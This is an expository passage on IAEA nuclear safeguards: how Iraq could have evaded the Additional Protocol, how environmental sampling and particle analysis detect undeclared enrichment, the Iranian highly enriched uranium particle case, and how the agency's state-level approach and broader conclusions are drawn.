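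Iraq might have tried to draw the site boundary tightly around its three declared facilities, leaving building 80 outside. The omission would have been conspicuous on a fenced research center, and the IAEA could have asked what the neighboring buildings were for. But the IAEA would then have needed a question to justify access to building 80, and Iraq could have offered an alternative to letting inspectors in.

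Hiding one facility can require lying about another, as Iraq's mill at Al Qaim illustrates. If Iraq had declared the mill's output but not the conversion plant that received it, the IAEA would have asked to see the stock of uranium. To keep the plant hidden, Iraq would have had to invent a buyer, understate production or deny that Al Qaim made uranium at all. The IAEA could have detected any of these lies, though it might well have missed a moderate understatement of a few years' output.

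Foreign suppliers might have revealed Al Jesira, since Iraq bought designs and equipment for it abroad. But Mayhew points out that Annex II still omits systems for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride, which the plant made as feed for EMIS. The list covers much of the equipment for EMIS itself, but a foundry that received an order for rough iron castings might still not have recognized them as parts of a separator.

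Among sites outside Tuwaitha, Tarmiya is the strongest case for the protocol. A government's tip would have been enough for complementary access, though Rosenthal and colleagues doubt it would have justified a special inspection. Inspectors who arrived a day later to take samples would have found the separators still in place, because Iraq could not have removed them overnight. But Iraq could have claimed that a military zone was off limits and offered samples from the edge, and the dispute might have given it time to dismantle the separators. The tip would also have had to reach the IAEA, which did not happen in 1990.

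Ash Sharqat had contained neither machines nor uranium, so samples would have been clean. Inspectors could then have looked around the nearly finished buildings. An inspector who already knew Tarmiya might have recognized the layout, but others would have learned little.

Bomb design is largely outside the protocol. Its definition of fuel-cycle research covers conversion, enrichment, fuel, reactors, reprocessing and certain waste processing, but not shaped explosives, detonators or computer models of an implosion. Under the protocol, Iraq could have done all of that work at Al Atheer without declaring it to the IAEA. If the IAEA had asked to visit, Iraq could have argued that questions about explosives had no bearing on its declaration. Inspectors could have answered that a bomb program implies undeclared uranium, but they would still have had to begin by taking samples, which cannot detect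 computer modeling.

Critics who want inspectors to have access at will can point to Al Atheer, where requiring inspectors to have a question connected with the state's declaration would have been a real obstacle. The requirement would have mattered less at Rashdiya, because Iraq concealed that site's role until 1995 even though inspectors had the legal right to enter any building in the country without giving a reason.

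## How environmental samples reveal undeclared nuclear work

When inspectors use the Additional Protocol to visit a place outside a state's declaration, they begin by collecting dust, which laboratories test for traces of past nuclear work. The IAEA introduced this method, called environmental sampling, as an inspection measure in 1996, and the protocol extended it beyond nuclear facilities. By 2021 inspectors had collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

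Environmental samples can contradict a government's account even after it has removed its equipment and rebuilt the room. They are much weaker evidence of who enriched any uranium found, or where. After inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, the IAEA needed about two years to trace most of them to a source.

### Why cleaning leaves traces

Nuclear plants leak a little of whatever they process. When workers at a centrifuge plant connect or disconnect cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, any gas that escapes reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, many of them around a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) across. Cutting uranium metal and dissolving reactor fuel also scatter particles. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concluded that even the best filters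 reduce these releases but don't eliminate them.

Cleaning rarely removes every particle because there are so many. One gram of uranium dioxide makes about 170 billion spheres 1 micrometer across. A crew that removed 99.9999 percent would leave about 170,000 behind in ducts, in cracks and under new paint. Tearing out the walls and floor would remove more, but the workers and trucks would carry some of the dust elsewhere.

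### From the wall to the laboratory

Inspectors usually take samples with a square of cotton cloth, 10 cm on each side. Inside a building, they wipe horizontal surfaces and equipment. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that they pay special attention to ventilation systems, where dust collects. They can also take soil, water or plants, but these usually come from some distance away, where the traces are more dilute.

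Contamination by a single stray particle could falsely suggest undeclared nuclear work, so the IAEA packs its sampling kits of cloths, gloves and bags in a clean room and checks that they carry no uranium or plutonium. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), by David Donohue, head of the agency's clean laboratory, adds that inspectors keep the kits under their control before and after use to prevent tampering.

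An inspector who visited an enrichment plant last week may still have particles from it on a sleeve. *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, a 2022 IAEA article by Wagman, reports that inspectors therefore swipe their own clothing before they start. If the laboratory later finds the same uranium on the clothing and on the wall, the wall sample proves little. Inspectors work in pairs, and one handles the used cloths while the other handles the clean equipment. They take several swipes at each spot so that different laboratories can check the same dust.

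The samples go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there replace the labels with codes so the analysts who measure a sample don't know which country it came from. The staff then screen the sample for radioactivity, which they can do without opening the bag, and use X-rays to look for uranium. The screening shows whether the sample is safe to handle in a clean laboratory and helps the IAEA choose further tests.

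Seibersdorf can analyze no more than a fifth of the samples in detail, as *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* explains. National laboratories in the IAEA's network analyze the rest. In 2025 the network had 26 laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, including some that handle only larger samples of nuclear material. The IAEA assigns each environmental sample to at least two laboratories. It also mixes in clean cloths and cloths with a known amount of material, without telling the laboratories which they are, so a report of uranium on a clean cloth reveals contamination at the laboratory.

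This arrangement makes it hard for one government to fake or hide a result through its own laboratory, because it would have to identify the coded sample and match the result reported by a laboratory elsewhere. The arrangement would not stop someone from planting real particles at the site before inspectors arrived.

### The whole cloth or single particles

In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the entire cloth, separate the uranium and plutonium, and measure the amount of each isotope. They first add a known quantity of another isotope so they can calculate the original amounts from the ratios. Bulk analysis is very sensitive to small total amounts. Wagman says it takes three to four weeks per sample on average.

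Bulk analysis gives only an average for all the uranium on the cloth, and ordinary dirt contains uranium. At a typical 3 parts per million, 3 milligrams of dust hold about 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of uranium. If the cloth also picked up a single micrometer-sized particle of uranium enriched to 90 percent, that particle would add about 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) and raise the average share of uranium-235 from 0.72 percent to less than 0.8 percent. A chemist might notice something slightly off, but could not tell from the average that bomb-grade uranium was on the cloth.

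Particle analysis avoids this by measuring the grains separately. The IAEA always does it, often alongside bulk analysis of another swipe. Each sample usually takes a few days. The right grains are hard to find. A staff member at the clean laboratory told RFE/RL that a swipe might contain five or ten particles of uranium among a million particles of dirt.

### How analysts find and measure one particle

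In the fission-track method, analysts spread the particles in a thin film against a sheet of plastic and put both into a research reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235, and the fragments leave trails in the plastic. Etching the plastic makes the trails visible under a microscope as a star around each uranium particle. Particles that contain more uranium-235 produce denser stars.

An analyst then picks out a promising particle and places it on a metal filament for thermal ionization mass spectrometry. The filament heats the particle until its atoms evaporate, some as charged ions. As in Iraq's EMIS machines, a magnet separates the ions by mass, and a detector counts the ions of each isotope.

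Fission-track analysis is slow and requires a reactor, so the IAEA leaves it to laboratories in its network. The method also favors large or highly enriched particles because they produce the densest star-shaped clusters of tracks. This helps analysts find bomb material, but they could overlook depleted uranium, which can be equally good evidence of enrichment.

Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) can measure the enrichment of uranium particles without a reactor. A beam of ions strikes the particles and knocks atoms off their surfaces. Some come off as ions, which the instrument sorts by mass. Analysts scan the beam across a disc covered with dust to make one map of uranium-235 and another of uranium-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing the maps shows its enrichment. Donohue describes automated runs that covered several square millimeters in over 200 images and could include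 several thousand uranium particles.

Some molecules weigh almost as much as a uranium atom and can distort the measurement. Newer, larger SIMS instruments separate most of them, but analysts still have to correct for uranium-235 atoms that have picked up a hydrogen atom, because these look like uranium-236. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* describes how the European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe uses such an instrument. The laboratory first locates the uranium among millions of dust particles and estimates its enrichment, then aims a fine beam at selected particles to measure all the uranium isotopes. It completes both steps within 24 hours but handles only about 100 samples a year.

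To look for plutonium, Seibersdorf also uses an electron microscope, in which heavy elements appear bright. An automatic search takes four to six hours. The microscope can measure the ratio of uranium to plutonium in a particle, but it cannot distinguish isotopes.

### The atoms in one micrometer

A single uranium dioxide particle 1 micrometer across contains enough atoms for a clear result. If the particle is a sphere, its volume is about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimeters. At 11 grams per cubic centimeter, it weighs 5.7 picograms, of which 5.1 are uranium. Since 238 grams of uranium contain 6.0 × 10²³ atoms, the particle contains about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ uranium atoms. In natural uranium, 0.72 percent of these, or 9 × 10⁷, are uranium-235.

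No instrument detects every atom. Suppose one counts 1 percent of them, which is more than some instruments can. A count of N random events typically varies by about √N, so its relative error is about 1/√N. For natural uranium, the instrument would count about 920,000 atoms of uranium-235, with an error of roughly 0.1 percent.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-235 in the sphere | Counted at 1 percent | Uranium-235 per 1,000 atoms of uranium-238 | Counting error of this ratio |
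|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72% (natural) | 9 × 10⁷ | 920,000 | 7.3 | 0.10% |
| 4% (power-reactor fuel) | 5 × 10⁸ | 5.1 million | 42 | 0.05% |
| 90% (bomb material) | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 115 million | 9,000 | 0.03% |

The ratio is almost six times the natural one for reactor fuel and more than 1,200 times for bomb material. The counting errors are negligible compared with these differences. If the instrument counted only one atom in 10,000, the errors would be ten times larger but still negligible.

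Real measurements can be less precise. *Isotopic ratios of uranium and caesium in spherical radioactive caesium-bearing microparticles* describes SIMS measurements of particles from the Fukushima nuclear accident, which typically yielded only several hundred counts of uranium-235. With 400 counts, the error is 5 percent of the measured value, so a particle of natural uranium would usually measure between 0.68 and 0.76 percent uranium-235. A measurement of 4 percent would be about 90 standard deviations above the natural level.

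Mixing is a more serious source of error. If the beam strikes a particle of natural uranium and an equally large particle enriched to 90 percent at the same time, the measured enrichment is about 45 percent, although nobody made uranium at that level. A single particle can also be a mixture. A review, *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys*, describes a uranium dioxide pellet in which large SIMS instruments could distinguish areas of low-enriched uranium from areas of depleted uranium. Analysts therefore need to measure many particles before being confident about an unusual value.

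The rarer isotopes are harder to measure. *Sample preparation for actinide isotopic analysis using FIB-SEM*, published in December 2025, describes using an ion beam to cut 2-nanogram pieces from a uranium dioxide pellet. The measurement uncertainty was 0.53 percent for uranium-235 and 11 percent for uranium-236. Each piece weighed about 350 times as much as the sphere in the table. The method lets investigators choose which part of a pellet to measure.

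### What the isotopes disclose

A uranium-235 share above or well below 0.72 percent shows that someone enriched uranium. The other isotopes help inspectors work out how and when the material was made.

| Measurement | What it can disclose |
|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | Enrichment raises it along with uranium-235; its exact level also depends on the ore and the process |
| Uranium-236 | Almost absent in nature; shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor |
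| Uranium-232 | Also forms in reactors, in much smaller amounts |
| Plutonium-240 relative to plutonium-239 | How long the fuel was in the reactor; bomb makers prefer a low ratio |
| Americium-241 relative to plutonium-241 | When someone last purified the plutonium |
| Cerium-144 relative to cesium-137 | How long ago spent fuel left the reactor |

An enrichment plant may have used uranium recovered from spent fuel, or it may have used natural uranium in equipment that still held some recovered uranium. Zsigrai, Nguyen and Berlizov found in *Gamma-spectrometric determination of 232U in uranium-bearing materials* (2015) that they could distinguish these cases by comparing the ratio of uranium-232 to uranium-235 with the enrichment. They measured gamma rays from pieces of material much larger than a speck of dust.

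Inspectors can use the last two rows of the table to estimate when nuclear work took place. Cerium-144 has a half-life of about 285 days and cesium-137 has one of 30 years, so the ratio of cerium to cesium falls by a factor of about 75 over five years. If a state says that a shielded cell has been idle for a decade and inspectors find plenty of cerium-144 there, somebody has used the cell more recently.

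Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium and sets the clock to zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms per remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is:

t = 14.3 years × ln(1 + R) / ln 2

An R of 0.27 means the plutonium was separated about five years ago, though the formula ignores the slow decay of americium. A state that claimed to have stopped separating plutonium ten years ago would have to explain the result.

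Dating uranium is much harder. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years. In a micrometer-sized particle enriched to 90 percent, about 1 percent of the uranium is uranium-234. Over ten years, about 3,600 of those atoms turn into thorium. An instrument that detected 1 percent of the thorium atoms would count 36, which would fix the age to within about two years at best. A particle of natural uranium the same size would produce only about 20 thorium atoms in ten years, and the instrument would usually count none. In mid-2025 the IAEA reported that its own laboratory and others in the network were still developing ways to date uranium particles.

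### First use in Iraq

The IAEA first used these techniques in 1991 in Iraq, where dust remained on surfaces after workers had removed the equipment. Analysts at Seibersdorf had to adapt their methods or develop new ones for the soil and building materials that inspectors brought back (Donohue and Zeisler, 1992).

The laboratories found uranium with an altered isotope ratio that matched nothing Iraq had declared. Some was extremely depleted. A centrifuge plant usually leaves 0.2 to 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste because extracting more isn't worth the cost. In electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), the pocket for uranium-238 collects very little uranium-235, even in a single pass. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the analysts concluded that only EMIS could have produced such uranium.

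The Office of Technology Assessment says the samples played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories. The defector and the reconnaissance photographs probably did more to lead inspectors to the magnets, but Iraq could accuse a defector of lying. It had no innocent explanation for the depleted uranium in the samples.

Other samples exposed the secret plutonium work and showed that Iraq's uranium came from three ore bodies, one of which supplied a domestic phosphate plant. From 1991 to 1998, inspectors used sampling to test Iraq's later declarations. The IAEA also used the techniques in South Africa, which had given up its bombs, and in North Korea, where they helped show that the government had understated its plutonium work.

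### The highly enriched particles in Iran

In 2003 the IAEA began sampling at Natanz, where Iran was building a centrifuge plant. Iran said it had never enriched uranium, and the IAEA took its first samples before Iran introduced uranium gas at the plant. That August the IAEA reported finding particles of highly enriched uranium there.

Iran answered that the particles must have come in on centrifuge parts bought abroad. This contradicted its earlier claim that the program was homegrown, so the samples had already exposed one false statement. But imported parts could innocently explain the enriched particles. One microgram of dust on a used part can hold more than 100,000 particles, and workers who assemble centrifuges will spread them.

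Inspectors also wanted to sample a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused until August 2003, and inspectors then found the building substantially remodeled. Their swipes still picked up both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It said it had enriched the uranium to only 1.2 percent uranium-235.

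The admission explained some of the low-enriched particles, but not the others. Inspectors found groups of particles at Iranian sites enriched to about 36 and 54 percent. Accidental mixtures would have given scattered values, so these groups suggested real batches of material. Iran had no known plant that could have produced them. It might have had a secret plant, bought enriched uranium, or received contaminated parts, but the isotope ratios of the Iranian samples could not show which explanation was right.

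Two findings cast doubt on the claim that all the uranium came from contaminated imported parts. In February 2004, the IAEA reported that Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. If the imports had been the only source, both sets of parts would probably have carried the same mixture. The particles enriched to about 36 percent were also concentrated in one room at Kalaye, whereas contamination from a whole shipment of parts might have spread more evenly.

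Iran had bought its centrifuge parts through the smuggling network of Pakistan's A. Q. Khan, and the IAEA needed samples from the place where they had been made. Pakistan did not let inspectors take swipe samples at its enrichment plants, but in May 2005 it sent centrifuge components to Vienna. The IAEA compared the uranium on these components with the particles from Iran. In September it reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of the foreign origin of most of the highly enriched uranium.

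This finding did not account for some of the highly enriched particles and much of the low-enriched uranium. The low-enriched uranium was probably harder to trace because Iran had made some itself. The comparison also depended on parts chosen by Pakistan, which had its own interest in closing the affair. Even so, contaminated imports remain the most likely source of most of the particles. A secret Iranian plant would have had to produce uranium that closely resembled the uranium on the Pakistani parts, and inspectors never found such a plant.

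In 2006 the IAEA found a few particles of highly enriched uranium on vacuum equipment at a technical university in Tehran. It said in February 2008 that Iran's explanation was not inconsistent with the data and that it no longer considered the question outstanding. This did not confirm the explanation, but the IAEA had no better evidence.

The measurements were correct throughout, but how the particles had reached Iran was disputed. To resolve most of that dispute, the IAEA needed help from a country outside the NPT, where it had no general right of inspection. After sampling the three undeclared Iranian locations in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA again had to ask Iran for an explanation.

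### Getting close enough

Inspectors have to reach a building, or at least its surroundings, to collect dust, and improvements at the Seibersdorf laboratories cannot make up for samples they were unable to take. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without reports on its affected nuclear facilities and access to verify them, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material (IAEA, 2026).

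Results also take longer than the laboratory times suggest, because inspectors must ship the samples, laboratories have queues, and analysts repeat surprising measurements. At Kalaye, about three months passed between the sampling in August 2003 and the report to the Board. A state could use such a delay to move equipment, though it would still have to explain the particles.

A trace also does not show how much material a state has. Ten particles could come from a laboratory test or from a plant that made enough material for several bombs.

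Inspectors could look for hidden facilities from a distance by taking samples at many points across a region, a method called wide-area environmental sampling. They did something similar in Iraq, and when they returned in 2002 they planned to draw river water through filters for an hour at a time, set up air samplers and test vegetation for tritium, which can indicate a reactor.

Air sampling across a country would be expensive, as the Office of Technology Assessment warned. As a rough estimate, if a hidden enrichment plant leaked 1 gram of uranium a year as micrometer-sized particles, the air 10 km downwind in a light breeze might contain one particle in every 150 cubic meters. Ordinary dust in the same air could hold a few thousand times as much natural uranium. A large air sampler would catch several of the plant's particles in a day, and SIMS could in principle find them. But the sampler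 must be downwind, and the estimate would not hold in rain or calm weather. The IAEA would need about 1,100 samplers to place one every 20 km across a country the size of Iraq. It would also need far more laboratory capacity than it has.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought rivers were more promising, because water gathers traces from a whole basin, but it wanted more research. Better instruments may also help. *Assessment of the actinide isotopic fingerprint and fractionation in soil samples* (Fichter, May 2026) presents work with a new accelerator mass spectrometer in Dresden that detects extremely small amounts of uranium, plutonium and similar elements. The researchers already knew where to sample, because the soil came from the main nuclear research site of the former East Germany.

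States with an Additional Protocol have agreed in principle to wide-area sampling. But under Article 9, the IAEA may not ask for access to do it until the Board of Governors has approved the method and its procedures, and the agency has consulted the state concerned. The Board has not approved them, so inspectors cannot use the protocol to sample a whole region to find out where to look.

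## How the IAEA judges a whole state

The IAEA cannot take dust samples across an entire country, so it has to judge, for each state separately, where the state might hide nuclear work and how hard to look. It uses this judgment to produce an inspection plan, called a state-level approach, and a finding that it reports every year. The most favorable finding covers undeclared as well as declared material, and 75 states received it for 2025. The value of that finding depends on how likely the IAEA was to notice a hidden program in those states, which is much harder to establish than the number of inspections.

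### Comparing the evidence

For each state, the safeguards department forms a "state evaluation group" from staff with the relevant expertise. The group checks whether the state's declarations agree with one another, then compares them with inspection results and outside information, as the IAEA explained to its members in August 2025.

Inspection results include measurements of nuclear material, environmental samples and data from remotely monitored equipment. Analysts also prepare a material balance report for every plant that handles nuclear material in loose form, such as powder or gas, and holds or processes more than one significant quantity. Outside information includes trade records, scientific papers, news reports and commercial satellite images. Some satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and others pass over the same place often enough for analysts to follow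 construction. Software collects open sources, and an analyst checks each item for relevance. Governments can also pass on intelligence.

A single piece of evidence rarely proves much. Suppose a state with one research reactor says it has no plans to reprocess spent fuel. Trade records show that a state company has bought lead-glass windows and remote manipulators, which could be for a laboratory that makes medical isotopes. Satellite images show a new building with a tall stack beside the reactor. Two chemists who used to write about plutonium separation have published nothing for three years. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they justify sending inspectors into the building.

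Combining sources can also mislead analysts if the sources are not independent. A newspaper article and a foreign government's warning may come from the same exile, and an analyst who counts them as two reports will be too confident.

### From possible routes to inspections

The inspection plan starts with acquisition path analysis, in which analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could get enough material for one bomb. The state could divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, buy material abroad or combine these. The analysts don't need to judge whether the government wants a bomb.

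Take an invented state that has the Additional Protocol in force. It owns a power reactor that runs on imported fuel, a small research reactor and a uranium mine, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Analysts might identify three paths:

| Path | What the state would have to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Build a secret reprocessing plant (15 months), then divert spent fuel from the power reactor and extract the plutonium (3 months) | 1.5 years |
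| Research reactor | Irradiate undeclared uranium to make 2 kg of plutonium a year (4 years), then extract it in secret (6 months) | 4.5 years |
| Enrichment | Divert ore, learn to make centrifuges, then build and run secret conversion and enrichment plants | 6 years |

Two groups of analysts could easily disagree about these times. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission therefore helped the IAEA define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. The table includes one path from each of the IAEA's three categories: "near term" (two years or less), "medium term" (two to five years) and "long term" (five years or more).

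The IAEA then sets a coverage goal for each path, which determines how much effort goes into detecting it. Paths that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get higher goals, and so do short paths, because they leave inspectors less time. If inspectors have a chance d of noticing a program in any one year, their chance of noticing it within T years is 1 − (1 − d)^T. To have an 80 percent chance of catching a program before it produces enough material, they need a yearly chance of about 24 percent on the six-year path, 30 percent on the research-reactor path and 66 percent on the spent-fuel path.

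Next, analysts divide each path into steps and set a target for detecting each step. On the spent-fuel path, inspectors can detect a diversion by counting the fuel assemblies in the pond and reviewing camera recordings. But a careful government would finish the secret plant before it touched the fuel, so this check would give warning only in the last three months. An earlier warning has to come from signs of the plant, such as construction in satellite images or a foreign supplier's export report. Inspectors can then investigate through complementary access, the protocol's short-notice visits.

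To check the research-reactor path, inspectors could look for unfamiliar objects in the core and swipe the shielded cells for traces of plutonium. To check the enrichment path, they could compare the mine's declared output with its size in satellite images and visit factories that can make centrifuge parts. They can do several of these checks in one trip.

The state evaluation group decides which measures to use and how often, within what the state's agreements allow. Senior managers and a departmental committee review the plan before the head of safeguards approves it. *ESARDA Contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept*, a paper on European research in this field, calls the change a move from "bottom-up" planning, which begins with facilities, to "top-down" planning, which begins with the state.

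Path analysis covers only the routes analysts take seriously. Experts listing Iraq's possible routes in 1985 would probably have left out EMIS. Standard assumptions help the IAEA treat states more consistently, but an error in them would affect every plan.

### The two findings

For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can report that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force and the completed evaluation shows no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the IAEA can report that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which it calls the broader conclusion. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the IAEA could draw meaningful conclusions about the absence of undeclared work where it was able to implement the protocol.

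The table shows the findings for 2025 on the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. The counts of 75 and 63 appear in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which the EU delivered to the Board that June. The other counts come from Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025.

| Situation in 2025 | States | Finding |
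|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All material remained in peaceful activities |
| Protocol in force, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material did |
| No protocol in force | 32 | Declared material did |
| Outdated small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None for declared material at several facilities |

A small quantities protocol suspends many safeguards duties for states with little or no nuclear material. Under the original version, the state need not send an initial report and the IAEA may not inspect. The IAEA therefore no longer draws any conclusion for states that still have the original version.

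When the IAEA draws only the narrower finding, it is not accusing the state of anything. By mid-2024 it had drawn up plans for 39 states that had the Additional Protocol in force but not the broader conclusion. Twenty-six of them had a small quantities protocol, so large and suspicious nuclear industries can hardly explain the delay. The first evaluation can take a long time even in a cooperative state. Morocco's Additional Protocol entered into force in 2011, but 2024 was the first year for which the IAEA drew the broader conclusion there.

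The IAEA's broader conclusion covers only the year in question, and the agency has to renew it annually. Governments like to advertise it. In the Gulf News article *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, Rasheed celebrated the UAE's fourth year with the IAEA's "highest" assurance.

### How much an empty search shows

The broader conclusion is that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The evidence that the state has no undeclared material is that analysts and inspectors looked for signs of hidden work and found none. A short calculation shows how much assurance this gives.

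Let p be the chance that a state has a hidden program before anyone looks for it, and d the chance that the IAEA would detect such a program in any one year. If there is a program, the chance that it escapes detection for n years is (1 − d)^n. If there is none, assume that the search always comes up empty. A clean record can then arise in two ways. Either the state has a program that the IAEA missed, which has a probability of p(1 − d)^n, or it has no program, which has a probability of 1 − p. The chance that a state with n clean years has a hidden program is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

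p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

The table starts from p = 5 percent.

| Yearly chance of detection | After 1 clean year | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.1% |

These inputs are illustrative, because so few states have run secret programs under safeguards that nobody can estimate either number well. But the table shows that a long clean record means little if the search was weak. With a 30 percent chance of detection each year, two clean years cut the odds of a hidden program roughly in half. With a 2 percent chance, the same reduction takes 34 years. Iraq's clean record in the 1980s came from a weak search like the second.

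The formula is also too optimistic because it treats each year as an independent test. A program that inspectors miss this year because it is in a tunnel will probably still be there next year. Suppose half of all possible programs have a 30 percent yearly chance of detection and the other half have none. After ten clean years, the chance of a hidden program is still 2.6 percent. It will never fall below that, however long the same inspections continue, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from programs they cannot find. A new method or access to a new kind of place might reduce it.

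Two other simplifications make a clean record seem more reassuring than it is. First, a government can start a program after years of honesty, so some of the risk returns each year. Second, innocent states sometimes produce puzzling samples or forget to declare a building. If a tenth of innocent states raised such a question each year, a clean year would be slightly weaker evidence of innocence, because they would be less likely to have one.

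### The charge of subjectivity

If two states own identical reactors but one has lied to inspectors before, p is higher for that state, and the formula implies that the IAEA should look harder there. This is awkward for an international body because many governments do not want IAEA officials deciding which members to trust.

The IAEA first applied its "state-level concept", the general idea behind the individual plans, to a limited group of states. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the IAEA's annual reports, starting with the one for 2009, described the concept as applicable to every state with a safeguards agreement. Some members, including countries with large nuclear industries, complained that nobody had explained how this would work or how it would stay within the IAEA's legal powers. In 2012 the General Conference, where all member states sit, asked for a report on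 the concept.

The IAEA's resulting report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), made the quarrel worse. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, calls the response "decidedly vitriolic" and says some states took the opportunity to question measures the IAEA had been using since the early 1990s.

Russia and other critics complained that the concept was subjective, because the IAEA proposed to consider factors such as the quality of a state's own accounting authority, its cooperation with inspectors and the IAEA's past experience there. Analysts can find indicators for parts of these factors but cannot meaningfully reduce them to a number. A government on bad terms with powerful members might therefore face more inspections than a friendly one with the same facilities.

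The critics also objected to the use of intelligence. Only a few governments have the satellites and spies to produce it, and they could direct inspectors toward their rivals. The accused state may never see the original evidence, which makes the accusation hard to rebut. The forged documents about Iraq and African uranium make these concerns reasonable.

After a year of consultations, the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, replied with the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The Secretariat assured members that the concept created no new rights or duties for states or inspectors. Each state's own agreements would still set the limits, and the IAEA would not use the concept to obtain the kind of access a protocol gives from states without one. The Secretariat also promised to consult each state's authorities when developing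 a plan. Delegates at that September's General Conference still argued over what a resolution should call "the primary basis for drawing conclusions", according to an IAEA committee record (2014).

The critics were partly right about subjectivity, but fixed rules also involve a judgment. If inspection effort depends only on declared material, most of it goes to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, and Iraq, with two small research reactors, would again get little attention. The procedure that the IAEA finished revising in 2024 leaves less room for favoritism. It sets coverage goals according to a state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the kind of conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it. Cooperation is not one of these factors, but it still matters indirectly because a state that withholds answers is less likely to get the broader conclusion.

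The problem with intelligence is harder to solve. Inspectors might never have found the files in Baghdad without intelligence, and a government may lose a source by revealing it. The IAEA's best protection is to treat a tip only as a reason to visit a place, and to base its conclusion on what inspectors find there. That works poorly if the state refuses the visit or has had time to clean up, because the IAEA may then have little evidence beyond the tip.

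The IAEA kept using the concept despite the dispute. By mid-2024 it had plans for 135 states with comprehensive agreements, which held 97 percent of the safeguarded nuclear material in all such states. Russia was among the 13 countries whose experts helped define the model undeclared facility. It may still object to the concept, but it now has some influence over the assumptions. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2024) names only France and Britain as nuclear-weapon states with such plans, so Russia was criticizing a method that the IAEA did not apply to Russian facilities.

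### When a state loses the broader conclusion

A state can lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because, according to the EEAS statement, conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared earlier. The IAEA saw nothing that raised a proliferation concern and still drew the narrower conclusion.

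A state that loses the broader conclusion faces no automatic penalty, and its agreements remain in force. The main practical effect is on routine inspection. In states with the broader conclusion, the IAEA can relax some of its checks on declared material. For example, it can aim to detect a diversion of spent fuel within a year instead of three months, because diverted fuel is of little use without a reprocessing plant and the IAEA has some assurance that no secret one exists. Once the conclusion lapses, the IAEA no longer has that assurance, and inspectors have reason to return to three months.

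The broader conclusion can also affect sanctions. In 2015 the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it reached that conclusion for Iran, in a resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Under that year's nuclear deal, some sanctions would have been lifted sooner if the IAEA had reached the conclusion early, but it never reached it at all.

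The IAEA cannot always reach the narrower finding either. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, inspectors could no longer check Iran's highly enriched uranium. At the end of July, the IAEA told Iran that verification was already overdue under the one-month detection goal (IAEA 2026). In June 2026, the EU told the Board that the IAEA still could not verify the uranium.

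## How undeclared programs in Iran, Libya and Syria came to light

After 1991, Iran, Libya and Syria, which all had comprehensive safeguards agreements, also turned out to have hidden major nuclear projects. Exiles or foreign governments exposed most of this work. Inspectors then visited the sites, or what was left of them, and established much of what had happened there. In South Korea and Egypt, the IAEA itself noticed early signs in dust samples and published papers, but the work in both countries was on a laboratory scale.

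### Natanz in 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a fuel factory, but that December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and identified the site as a centrifuge plant. American officials said they had already known about the site, and many observers suspect that a government gave the group its information.

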